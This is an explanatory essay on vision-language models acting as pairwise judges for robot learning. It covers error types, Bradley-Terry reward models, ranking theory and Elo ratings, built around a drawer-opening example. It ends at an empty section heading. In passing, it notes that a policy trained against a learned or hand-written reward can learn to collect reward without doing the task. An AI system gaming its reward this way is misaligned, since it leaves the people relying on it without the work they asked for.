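# Errors in vision-language model comparisons, and why the ranking can still be right

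## What the judge is asked and what counts as an error

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Robotics researchers use VLMs as judges. They show the model two pictures of a robot's surroundings, state a goal in words, and ask which picture is closer to the goal. The answers help train the robot, which would otherwise need a hand-written measure of success for every new task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use large pretrained models to assess robot behaviour. One of the survey's five families consists of methods that ask which of two things is better.

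VLM judges make many mistakes, but even one that gets a large share of its comparisons wrong can produce a ranking with the right item on top. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) reports that in its robot experiments the best picture "consistently rises to the top" despite the VLM's errors. A ranking combines many answers, and whether a wrong one damages it depends on the kind of error and on what the ranking is for.

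The setting is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of rewards over time. A good reward is hard to write by hand. Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that a reward of one for an open drawer and zero for everything else gives no guidance to a robot that has never opened a drawer. More detailed hand-written rewards can lead the agent to collect points without doing the task. An alternative is a reward model, a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score, which the policy learns to maximise.

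### Ten images of a drawer

For example, ten images might show a robot arm in front of a drawer. The drawer is shut in image 1 and opens 2 cm further in each following image, until it is fully open at 18 cm in image 10. Ten images make 45 pairs, or 90 questions if we show the judge every pair in both orders.

The wording of the question varies little between research groups. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) first ask the VLM what each image shows and whether the two differ with respect to the goal, for example "to open the drawer". They then give the model its own description and ask for a single number: 0 if the first image achieves the goal better, 1 if the second does, and −1 if the description leaves this unclear or there is no difference. Müller and Kudenko put everything into one request. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the model analyse each side separately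 before comparing them, and encourage it to be cautious. In all these versions, the label is first image, second image or no preference. "No preference" can mean either that the states are equal or that the judge cannot tell them apart.

Identifying a wrong label requires a true order that does not come from the judge. In a simulator the positions of all objects are known, so Wang and colleagues can measure progress on this task by how far the drawer has been pulled out. By that measure, the higher-numbered image in any pair from the ten-image example shows more progress.

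In many frames of real recordings, the arm is still reaching for the handle and the drawer has not moved. Müller and Kudenko rank states by the object's distance from its goal position, and use the gripper's distance from the handle only to break ties. They also describe a case where this rule is open to dispute, in which one picture shows the drawer further open but the gripper has lost the handle, and the other shows a firm grip but the drawer has moved less. Either answer is defensible until someone decides whether the drawer's position or the grip matters more. Some "errors" in published accuracy figures are probably disagreements of this sort, and others occur because a fixed camera does not show everything the simulator tracks.

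### How to compute accuracy

Accuracy is the share of stated preferences that match the true order. It excludes "no preference" answers because most methods also drop them from training.

Müller and Kudenko give a full count for a simulated drawer-opening task. They took 100 pictures from two expert runs, paired each picture with every other and with itself, in both orders, and put the resulting 10,000 questions to Ovis2, an open VLM with 16 billion parameters. The model chose the first image 567 times and the second 9,335 times, and gave no preference 98 times. That leaves 9,902 stated preferences, of which 47.7%, or about 4,720, were right. Answering "second" every time would have scored 49.5%. (The figure is not exactly half because 100 of the questions compare a picture with itself and have no right winner.)

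A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which pairs the judge was given. Wu and colleagues tested five VLMs on frames from a drawer-opening demonstration and averaged the results. For near ties, with frames one to five steps apart, the models gave no preference 61% of the time and were right in 61% of the remaining cases. For frames more than 30 steps apart, the two figures were 12% and 99%. So 100 near ties yield about 24 right labels, 15 wrong ones and 61 blanks, while 100 easy pairs yield about 87 right labels and one wrong. Accuracy on the two sets combined is about 87%, even though half the pairs are near ties, because most near ties get no preference and are left out of the calculation. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore perform quite differently on the same ten images.

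### From labels to a reward model

A label records only which image won, while a reward model has to return a score for any image at all. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score s gives

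P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to every image's score doesn't change the model's predictions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this model to train neural networks on human comparisons of short video clips. They noted that it resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, where a difference in points also predicts who wins.

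To fit the network, one adjusts its scores until the labels look as probable as possible. The penalty for each label, known as the cross-entropy loss, is

loss = −ln P(the image the judge chose beats the other).

Suppose the network gives image 8 a score of 1.5 and image 3 a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that image 8 wins is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the judge picks image 8, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap. If the judge wrongly picks image 3, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The wrong label has a larger effect because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the network gave to the other outcome, which is 0.73 for the wrong label and 0.27 for the right one.

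One wrong label can offset nearly three right ones at first, but its pull weakens as the gap between the two scores closes. With seven right labels and three wrong ones for this pair, the total loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.85, where the predicted chance is 0.7. Image 8 is still ahead, though by less than it would be with error-free labels.

Wrong labels do more harm when the network is already confident. At a score difference of 6, the lower-scored option has a predicted 1 in 400 chance of being chosen, and the loss is 6 if the label favors it. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the choice is obvious. No outcome then has a predicted chance below 5%, so the loss from a single label cannot exceed 3.

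Papers also differ in how they treat "no preference". Christiano et al. kept pairs that the human called equally good, counting them as half a win for each side, which draws the two scores together, but discarded pairs that the human could not compare. Wang et al. and Wu et al. discarded every pair without a stated preference, so their reward models never learned from a label that two states are about equal.

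### Three standards of success

A ranking of the ten images can be judged by three standards. The strictest requires all ten to be in the right order. A looser one requires only that image 10 be in first place. The loosest requires only that the first-place image be close to the best, say within 4 cm of fully open, which is true of images 8, 9 and 10.

A simple hypothetical judge shows how far apart these standards are. It is always right on images 4 cm or more apart, and it is right 61% of the time on neighbouring images, the near-tie figure from Wu and colleagues. It sees each of the 45 pairs once and must always choose, and its errors are independent. The images are then ranked by number of wins.

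| Standard | What has to go right | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole order right | All nine comparisons of neighbours | About 1% |
| Best image on top | Image 10 beats image 9 | 61% |
| Top image within 4 cm of the best | Nothing further | 100% |

The first two figures exclude lucky tie-breaks, which would raise them slightly. The last row holds because an image that loses only to its neighbours cannot fall far in the ranking. If image 10 loses to image 9, then image 9 takes first place or shares it with image 10 and possibly image 8. This judge is right in 92% of its comparisons on average, yet it almost never gets the whole order right. A real VLM also sometimes errs on images that are far apart, so 100% is too high, but the difference between the first and last rows is not just a result of the numbers chosen.

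Ranking theory supports the same conclusion. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that getting the whole order right is equivalent to getting the top k items right for every k. For ten images, that means nine boundaries, with a near tie at each. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) gives a lower bound on the comparisons needed that grows with the inverse square of the gap between items, where the gap is how far the judge's accuracy on the pair exceeds 50%. Settling a pair at 61% accuracy therefore takes about 19 times as many questions as settling one at 99%, ignoring logarithmic factors. Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues conclude in *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) that an exact ranking typically needs a prohibitive number of comparisons, while an approximate one is often adequate.

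Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, define an item as close to the best if it beats the true best with probability at least 1/2 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. Image 9 beats image 10 in 39% of comparisons, so it passes at ε = 0.12. For a fixed tolerance and confidence, finding such an item takes a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items n, while ranking all the items nearly correctly takes at least on the order of n log n.

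This definition measures closeness by how easily the judge confuses two items, not by physical distance. The two measures agree as long as images that look alike to the judge are also alike in what matters for the task. If the robot's arm hides the drawer, the judge may rate a shut drawer and an open one as nearly tied, so an item that is "nearly best" by this definition may be useless to the robot.

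### Random, systematic and persistent errors

A random error occurs with a fixed probability, regardless of what the images show or how the judge answered before. If such a judge compares images 3 and 8 a hundred times, it may wrongly pick image 3 ten times, in no particular pattern. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates this by reversing a correct label with a probability of 10%. It also simulates a judge whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and so become more frequent as two items get closer in value. The probability of these errors depends on what is shown, so they are not strictly random, but they do not favour any particular kind of state.

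Adding more comparisons does not remove a systematic error. If the arm in image 4 covers the front edge of the drawer, so that a drawer open by 6 cm looks open by 13 cm, image 4 will keep beating images 5, 6 and 7. Order bias is also systematic, but it depends on an image's position rather than its content. Wu and colleagues encountered it when they started from the prompt of Wang and colleagues, and Ovis2 is an extreme case in the count above, with 94% of its stated preferences going to the second image. A judge that always answers "second" is right about images 3 and 8 in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy ends up near 50% without any randomness.

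Persistent errors recur whenever the judge is asked about the same pair. The judge may prefer image 6 to image 7 every time because of some detail in those two files, yet place both images correctly against the other eight. The error need not be part of a wider pattern. Asking again brings no new information, whereas Heckel and colleagues, like most of the theory, assume that each answer is an independent draw.

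### What the comparisons are for

Zakharov and Whiteson use comparisons to rate a small set of candidate states, at most ten pictures at a time, and make the top-rated one the robot's target. The loosest of the three standards is enough for this, provided the tolerance suits the task. Wang and colleagues train a reward model on the labels, using up to 20,000 questions for the drawer task, and train the policy to maximise the model's scores. Liang and colleagues explain that this is more demanding because a policy optimised against a reward can learn to reach states where the reward is wrong, whereas choosing among candidates requires only their order.

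Müller and Kudenko keep the task's own reward, one point per step with the drawer open, and use the learned scores only as hints. At each step they add to this reward the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. Whatever the scores are, adding hints in this form does not change which policies are optimal, though bad labels can slow the robot's learning.

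## Why independent errors cancel over many comparisons

Suppose a judge compares images 3 and 8 of the drawer, and each answer is independently right with probability 70%. If we ask it three times and take the majority, the result is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. Five answers raise this to 84%, and fifteen raise it to 95%. The judge's error rate stays the same, but with more answers, the wrong ones are less likely to outnumber the right ones.

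The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785 for groups of people who vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that his theorem assumes every voter is right with the same probability p, p is above one half, and the voters err independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, which avoids ties) and approaches 1. It approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of right votes settles near p, which is above one half, as the group grows.

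Hoeffding's inequality shows how fast this happens. For m independent answers, the chance that the share of right answers falls at least t below p is no more than exp(−2mt²). The majority can fail only if the share drops by p − ½ or more, so

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²).

The right-hand side equals 5% when m is about 1.5 / (p − ½)². This bound is cautious because it covers every value of p and m with one formula. An exact binomial calculation shows that fewer than half as many answers are enough.

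| Accuracy on the pair | Answers for 95% confidence, Hoeffding bound | Answers for 95% confidence, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38 | About 15 |
| 60% | 150 | About 65 |
| 55% | 600 | About 270 |

Halving a judge's margin over 50% accuracy roughly quadruples the number of answers needed for an equally reliable majority. At exactly 50%, no number is enough, and below that, more answers make the majority more likely to be wrong. If a judge is 45% accurate, the majority of 270 answers is wrong 95% of the time.

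### Counting wins

Asking 270 questions about one pair is impractical for most projects. It is more common to compare each image with many different opponents, and errors can then cancel across opponents as well as across repetitions. The simplest way to combine the answers is to rank the images by number of wins.

Take n items and a judge with the same accuracy p on every pair. The item of rank r, where rank 1 is the best, has n − r items below it and r − 1 above it. It beats each item below it with probability p. It beats each item above it only when the judge errs, with probability 1 − p. If it meets every other item equally often, its expected share of wins is

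[(n − r)p + (r − 1)(1 − p)] / (n − 1).

For the ten drawer images and a judge with 65% accuracy, this gives the following values.

| Image | Rank | Expected share of wins | Expected wins in one round of nine comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (fully open) | 1 | 0.650 | 5.85 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.617 | 5.55 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.517 | 4.65 |
| 1 (shut) | 10 | 0.350 | 3.15 |

The expected shares are in the right order even though the judge gets more than a third of its comparisons wrong. The order is right for any p above one half, because each step down the ranking lowers the expected share by (2p − 1) / (n − 1).

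The actual counts vary around these averages. In one full round of 45 comparisons, the difference between two images' win counts has a standard deviation of about 2.1. (Each image has eight comparisons with other opponents. Their direct comparison moves the difference by two instead of one, so it adds as much variance as four of the others, and the total is 20 × 0.65 × 0.35, or 4.55.) Image 10 has an expected lead of 2.7 wins over image 1, and it finishes ahead in 85% of rounds, level in 8% and behind in 7%. Its expected lead over image 9 is only 0.3 wins, and it finishes ahead in 47% of rounds, level in 18% and behind in 35%.

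The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root. Two rounds are enough to put image 10 ahead of image 1 with about 95% probability. Putting it ahead of image 9 with the same probability takes about 140 rounds, or 6,300 comparisons. Bad images therefore fall out of contention early, and nearly all the comparisons are needed only to separate the best image from the second best.

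Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how close to fully open the top-ranked image must be. If within 4 cm is close enough, image 7 is the closest image that must not rank first. After about 16 rounds, image 10 is ahead of image 7 with 95% probability.

### When errors gather on near ties

A judge with uniform accuracy is as likely to confuse a shut drawer with an open one as to confuse two neighbouring images. The Bradley-Terry model is more plausible because the judge's accuracy rises with the difference in score. Suppose the ten images have evenly spaced scores and the judge is right on neighbours 61% of the time, as real VLMs were on the near ties that Wu and colleagues tested. Neighbouring scores then differ by ln(0.61 / 0.39), or 0.45, and the model gives an accuracy of 71% for images 4 cm apart, 90% for images 10 cm apart and 98% for the shut and fully open drawers.

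This judge's average accuracy over the 45 pairs is 80%, so we can compare it with a judge that is 80% accurate on every pair. Both make about nine errors per round, but on different pairs.

| | Same accuracy on every pair | Bradley-Terry errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on images at most 4 cm apart | 38% | 64% |
| Errors on images at least 10 cm apart | 33% | 10% |
| Average distance between the confused images | 7.3 cm | 4.7 cm |
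| Expected share of wins, image 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Expected share of wins, image 9 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Expected share of wins, image 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Bradley-Terry errors push the poor images further down, so they are less likely to win. They do not make it easier to find the exact best image, because the gap between the best image and the second best is about 0.07 in both columns.

Errors on near ties matter little because the two images are so close. The expected loss from a comparison is the distance between the images multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly. As the images get closer, that chance rises towards one half, but the distance falls towards zero. Suppose we settle each pair by a majority of 100 answers from this judge. The expected loss is then highest for images about 0.7 cm apart, where the majority is wrong about 23% of the time and the average loss is 0.15 cm. It is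 lower for images further apart because the majority is rarely wrong about them. The peak loss shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so 400 answers would halve it.

### How many comparisons win counting takes

These examples assume a particular kind of judge. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and Wainwright proved a theorem that holds for any table of win probabilities, as long as every comparison has one winner and the outcomes are independent. The theorem doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula or a consistent order between items.

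They give each item a score, which is its probability of beating an item drawn at random from the whole set (itself included, as a coin flip). The goal is to find the k items with the highest scores. What matters is the separation Δ, the difference between the score of the item ranked k and that of the item ranked k + 1. The theorem assumes a random schedule in which each item takes part in c comparisons on average. If

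Δ ≥ 8 √(ln n / c),

then ranking by wins returns exactly the right k items, with a failure probability of at most 1/n¹⁴. Shah and Wainwright also proved a matching lower bound. If the separation can be as small as one seventh of √(ln n / c), every possible method fails with probability at least one seventh for some table of win probabilities. This remains true even if the method may assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the worst case, then, a more sophisticated method can improve on win counting only by a constant factor.

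That constant can be large in practice. For ten images and 65% accuracy, Δ is 0.03, and the condition requires about 164,000 comparisons per image. The direct calculation above gave about 1,260 per image for separating the top two. Most of the difference arises because the theorem covers every possible table and guarantees a tiny failure probability. The condition is therefore more useful for estimating how the required number of comparisons grows than for choosing how many to run.

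If accuracy is ½ + γ on every pair, Δ equals 2γ/n, because moving up one place in the ranking changes the odds against only one opponent. On the order of n³ log n / γ² comparisons in total are then enough to recover the exact order, by Shah and Wainwright's result. Doubling the number of images multiplies this total by a little more than eight.

The theorem also applies to looser goals. If the winner only has to be one of the best three items, the relevant gap is between the scores of the first and fourth items. For a uniform judge, this gap is three times as wide as the one between the first and second, so the same guarantee takes about a ninth of the comparisons. The drop from 140 rounds to 16 in the drawer example follows the same rule.

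Shah and Wainwright also tested win counting on answers from human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers compared distances between cities (17% of comparisons were wrong), the pitch of piano keys (20%), and the number of spelling mistakes in texts (40%). Counting wins recovered the top quarter of items with fewer errors than Spectral MLE, a more elaborate method that relies on the Bradley-Terry model. The results for the spelling task fluctuated a lot, probably because it had only eight items and the highest error rate.

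The theorem is general, but it defines the "best" item as the one with the highest average chance of winning according to this judge. A systematic error can therefore put the wrong item first, and more comparisons will not correct the ranking.

### Spectral and maximum-likelihood methods

Win counting treats all wins alike, which is fair only if the items face similar opponents. Suppose the Bradley-Terry judge described above compares image 6 only with images 1, 2 and 3, and image 10 only with images 7, 8 and 9. Image 6 wins 85% of its comparisons on average and image 10 only 70%, so win counting ranks image 6 higher, even though image 10 is better.

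Maximum likelihood corrects for the strength of each item's opponents. It fits Bradley-Terry scores by the same criterion that trains a reward model, but with one free score per item instead of a neural network. At the best fit, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair is compared equally often, an item with more wins must therefore have a higher score, so the ranking is the same as the one from counting wins.

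Spectral methods compute similar scores in a different way. The best known, Rank Centrality, sets up a random walk over the items. The larger the share of comparisons another item has won against the current one, the more likely the walk is to move to it. In the long run, the walk spends most of its time on the strongest items. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the time spent on each item is proportional to the exponential of its score.

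In *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2016) worked out how many comparisons it takes to find the top k items under this model. They measure the separation as the difference in strength between the items ranked k and k + 1, divided by the greatest strength in the set. For n items, any method needs on the order of n log n comparisons divided by the square of this separation. Rank Centrality alone achieves that order if the schedule includes at least about √(log n / n) of all possible pairs. Their proof does not cover sparser schedules, where they suspect that a spectral method alone may no longer be sufficient.

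These results give only the order of growth. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, compared the constants. Maximum likelihood achieves the best possible constant, while the spectral method generally needs more comparisons for the same reliability. This disadvantage vanishes only in special cases, such as when the items fall into two groups and all items within a group are equally strong. An earlier experiment used that arrangement, which explains why it found no difference between the methods. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with more varied strengths, maximum likelihood always did better, usually by a wide margin.

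Their proofs require the range of scores to stay below a fixed limit. A set of images that runs from a shut drawer to an open one may have a wide range, and the known bounds on the error in estimated scores grow exponentially with that range. Jang and colleagues suggest first removing items with very low scores, for example by counting wins.

Both methods also depend on the model being roughly right. In simulations with 500 items, Shah and Wainwright added a single item that always beat a quarter of the others and always lost to the rest. Spectral MLE, which refines the output of Rank Centrality with a likelihood step, then failed to identify the top 125 items, while win counting still found them all. It also did better when the answers came from two groups of people with opposite preferences. So a full, even schedule favours win counting, and a sparse or uneven one favours a fitted model,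 provided that the judge's answers come close to following it. (Elo ratings, by contrast, change after every comparison instead of being fitted to all the answers together.)

### Choosing pairs adaptively

If only the best image matters, most of the 45 pairs are not worth asking about. Once image 2 has lost several comparisons, there is little reason to ask whether it beats image 1. An adaptive method uses the answers so far to choose the next pair.

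For example, a knockout tournament among ten images takes nine matches, and no image plays more than four. If the majority of 53 answers from the judge with 65% accuracy decides each match, the better image loses a match about 1.2% of the time. Image 10, the best, wins the tournament if it wins its own matches, so the chance that it fails is at most about 5%. The tournament takes 477 comparisons, while counting wins over full rounds takes 6,300 just to put image 10 ahead of image 9. Part of the reduction comes from deciding each match directly. Win counting gives the direct comparison of images 10 and 9 little weight, and when accuracy is uniform, their results against the other eight images add noise without helping to separate them.

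Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020) developed more efficient methods in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume a true order in which the judge's accuracy does not fall as items get further apart. They also assume that the judge's margin over 50% on two distant items is at most the sum of its margins on the steps between them. Both the uniform judge and the Bradley-Terry judge meet these conditions.

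Their method for finding nearly best items picks a random item as a pivot and compares the others with it. It stops comparing an item once the answers are clear enough, and sorts the items into three piles: better than the pivot, worse, or too close to call. To find a single item, the method repeats the process on the "better" pile and ignores the rest. If that pile is empty, the pivot or any item close to it is good enough. For n items, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the method needs on the order of (n / ε²) log(1/δ) comparisons, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

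Finding the exact best item takes more comparisons. As in exact ranking, the number needed to rule out each rival grows with 1/g², where g is the judge's probability of choosing the best item over that rival, minus 50%. For the Bradley-Terry judge and the ten drawer images, 1/g² is 83 for image 9, 23 for image 8, and 44 for the other seven rivals combined. More than half the comparisons therefore go into ruling out image 9, and a user who would accept image 9 can skip those comparisons.

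Some adaptive methods save more comparisons than others. An adaptive method that estimates each item's average share of wins has the same weakness as win counting when accuracy is the same for every pair. Ren and colleagues point out that at 67% accuracy, such a method needs at least on the order of n² comparisons to separate the best two of n items. Their own method needs about n, up to logarithmic factors.

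In *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) went further and found a method that is optimal, including constants, as the allowed failure probability goes to zero. They observed that any wrong top-k set must reverse at least one pair made up of an item in the true set and an item outside it. With ten images and k equal to 1, there are nine such pairs. The method repeatedly estimates which of these pairs is most at risk of being reversed and shifts its questions to the comparisons that best reduce that risk.

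In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, which allowed a 1% chance of failure, every method returned the right set each time. The new method used the fewest comparisons when scores were drawn at random from a fixed range. When scores were evenly spaced, it needed more comparisons as the number of items grew, while the method by Ren and colleagues did not. Goldberger and Rudi attribute this increase to a stopping rule that is too cautious at ordinary confidence levels.

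Results on real data are mixed. Ren and colleagues cite a 2013 crowdsourcing experiment in which an adaptive method did almost as well as a non-adaptive one with only 3% of the comparisons. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports almost no difference in accuracy between adaptive ranking and plain win counting on two datasets, with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons. The adaptive method was too conservative, so it left many pairs unresolved. It was also slower because each question depended on earlier answers, while win counting can send all its questions at once. However, the test measured how accurately each method estimated every item's share of wins, not how well it found the top item, which is the task where adaptive selection helps most.

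### What has to hold for errors to cancel

All of this depends on the judge being right more than half the time, its errors being independent, each item appearing in enough comparisons, and the candidates including a good state.

Repetition corrects errors only on pairs where the judge is right more than half the time, and average accuracy above one half doesn't guarantee this for every pair. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 78%. With unlimited repetition, the majority vote becomes right on the first group and wrong on the second, so accuracy rises only to 80%. Counting each item's wins across all its opponents can still identify the best item despite a few misjudged pairs, as long as that item keeps the highest average share of wins.

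Independence is hard to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts or working conditions. Repeated answers from one VLM share even more, because they come from the same two pictures, the same prompt and the same network. Persistent errors, which recur each time the comparison is repeated, are the extreme case of this dependence. Looking at each set of shared conditions separately can restore independence, but then the judge has to be right more than half the time under every set, including the misleading ones. Independence and this level of accuracy rarely occur together in practice.

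The comparisons also have to link all the items. If images 1 to 5 are never compared with images 6 to 10, the answers cannot show which group is better. When pairs are chosen at random, Jang and colleagues require each item to be compared with more than about log n others on average, which is about seven for a set of 1,000.

Most of the methods also assume one ranking that holds in every situation. That is reasonable for ten pictures and one goal, but less so when the comparisons come from many different situations. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this problem for language models that users compare on different tasks. Suppose model A is better by 0.2 points in 60% of cases and model B is better by 0.5 points in the other 40%. B is better on average. But if answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these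 differences multiplied by ten, A wins 88% of the comparisons in the first group and almost none in the second, or 53% overall. With one comparison per case, A ranks first however many cases there are. Aiyer and Shao show that several comparisons within each case solve the problem, and that the number per case has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is here the smallest difference in average quality between two models.

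Finally, the top-ranked state can only be one that is already in the ranking. If the robot has never opened the drawer more than 6 cm, even an error-free judge will put image 4 on top. A method that uses the top-ranked state as a goal therefore has to keep adding new states as the robot explores.

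## How Elo ratings respond to wrong results

Elo ratings suit a growing set of candidates because they don't have to be recomputed from scratch with every new image. Each comparison changes only the ratings of the two items involved, and the method stores one number per item and no past answers. GoalLadder rates its candidate goals with Elo. The drawback is that the ratings never stop changing, so at any point a few wrong answers can temporarily put a worse item ahead.

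### The two formulas

Arpad Elo, a physicist, developed the system for chess in 1959. Before a comparison between items A and B, with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

After the comparison, A's rating changes by K(S − E), and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. S is 1 if A wins, 0 if it loses and ½ for a draw, which can stand for "no preference". K sets the step size and is commonly 32.

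The scale of 400 is a convention. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) traces it to the US Chess Federation, which already grouped players into classes 200 points wide. On this scale, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%, or about three quarters.

Suppose A is the better item, both start at 1500, and the judge gets the first comparison wrong and the next three right.

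| Comparison | Winner | Expected score of A | New rating of A | New rating of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (wrong) | 0.50 | 1484 | 1516 | −32 |
| 2 | A | 0.45 | 1501 | 1499 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 0.50 | 1517 | 1483 | 35 |
| 4 | A | 0.55 | 1532 | 1468 | 63 |

One right answer more than makes up for the wrong one, because the wrong answer had left A rated lower and an unexpected win earns more points. The order of the answers also matters. After four comparisons, A leads by 63 points if the wrong answer comes first and by 48 if it comes last. With four right answers, A would lead by 112.

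### Elo as gradient descent

Elo's formula for the expected score is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. One unit of Bradley-Terry score equals u Elo points, where u = 400 / ln 10, or about 174.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is equal in size to the probability given to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 1 − E if A wins. A gradient step therefore raises A's score by the learning rate times 1 − E and lowers B's by the same amount. This is the Elo update with a learning rate of K/u, which is about 0.18 when K = 32.

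Szczecinski (2026) shows in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* that the match is exact only for the logistic curve. Elo used the normal curve, but the difference is small in practice.

### Where the ratings settle

Suppose A beats B with probability p every time. A's rating then changes by K(p − E) on average, which is zero when the expected score equals p. Solving for the lead gives

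lead = 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

An item that wins 60% of the time settles about 70 points ahead, and one that wins 80% settles about 241 points ahead. The conversion table from the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives 72 and 240. The step does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect where the ratings settle.

Random errors shrink the gaps between ratings. If a judge always picked the better item, that item's lead would keep growing, but more and more slowly. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, an item that would have won 80% of its comparisons wins 74%, and its lead settles at 182 points instead of 241. The better item still has the higher equilibrium rating as long as it wins more than half the time.

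### How much the ratings keep moving

At equilibrium the lead is right on average, but each answer still changes it. Two effects balance. Each comparison between A and B changes the lead by 2K(S − E), which adds 4K²p(1 − p) to its variance. There is also a pull back towards equilibrium. If the lead is d points too high, the expected score is too high by about d × p(1 − p)/u, so the next comparison lowers the lead by 2Kp(1 − p)d/u on average. When the variance is V, this pull removes about 4Kp(1 − p)V/u per comparison. Setting the two amounts equal gives

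V = K × u.

The judge's accuracy does not affect the standard deviation of the lead, because a more accurate judge produces less noise but also a weaker pull toward the average lead. For a step of 32, the standard deviation is √(32 × 174), or about 75 points.

An item that wins 60% of its comparisons with another has an equilibrium lead of 70 points, slightly less than one standard deviation. If the lead follows a normal distribution, the better item is ahead about 83% of the time, however long the process runs. An item that wins 80% of the comparisons is ahead more than 99% of the time.

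This calculation is approximate because it replaces the logistic curve with a straight line near the equilibrium. Szczecinski's formula for a larger pool, Ku/2 per rating, gives the same variance for the difference between two ratings if their errors are independent. He tested the formula in simulations with 30 players. At an average step of 20, the variance per rating was 1,762, compared with a predicted 1,740. At a step of 60, it was 5,807, or 11% above the predicted 5,220. Even if the variance at a step of 32 were also 11% above the prediction, the 83% would fall only to about 81%.

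For the ten drawer images and the Bradley-Terry judge that is right on neighbours 61% of the time, the ratings of neighbouring images settle 78 points apart. At any given moment, the probability that image 10 is rated above image 9 is about 85%. It is 98% for image 8 and over 99% for image 7. Fixed-step Elo therefore often ranks the wrong image first, but the image it ranks first is almost always within 4 cm of fully open.

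As a rule of thumb, Szczecinski suggests calling one item better than another only if its rating is at least √(Ku) higher. FIDE uses a step K of 10 for players who have reached 2400, which makes the threshold about 42 points. In FIDE's March 2026 list, consecutive players in the top 20 were less than 20 points apart.

When ratings are noisy, a lead also means a smaller chance of winning than the standard formula gives. In the simulation with a step of 60, predictions fitted the results best when Szczecinski divided all rating differences by about 1.45. A 100-point lead then meant a 60% chance of winning instead of 64%.

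The effect of any single error fades. A wrong answer leaves the better item's lead 64 points smaller than a right answer would have. If the two items keep being compared and the better one wins 60% of the time, each further comparison removes about 9% of the remaining difference, so about 6 points remain after 25 comparisons.

### How fast a new item climbs

Suppose a new image enters at the average rating of its opponents and wins 80% of its comparisons. At first it gains 32 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 9.6 points per comparison on average. The gain shrinks as its rating rises. Near equilibrium, each comparison closes a fraction Kp(1 − p)/u of the remaining distance, so the time constant is

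u / (Kp(1 − p)) = 174 / (32 × 0.16), or about 34 comparisons.

In this time the remaining distance falls to 37% of what it was. The opponents' ratings stay roughly fixed here because the new image is compared with many different ones. When two items are compared only with each other, both ratings move and the gap closes twice as fast. From the start, where progress is faster, the image covers half of its 241 points in about 18 comparisons and 90% in about 68.

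For nearly equal items, p(1 − p) is ¼ and the time constant is 4u/K, or 22 comparisons. An older text, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives a similar figure. In it, a rating takes about 75 games to "turn over" with a step of 10, 50 with a step of 15 and 30 with a step of 25. These figures equal 750 divided by the step, which would give 23 games for a step of 32.

### What has been proved

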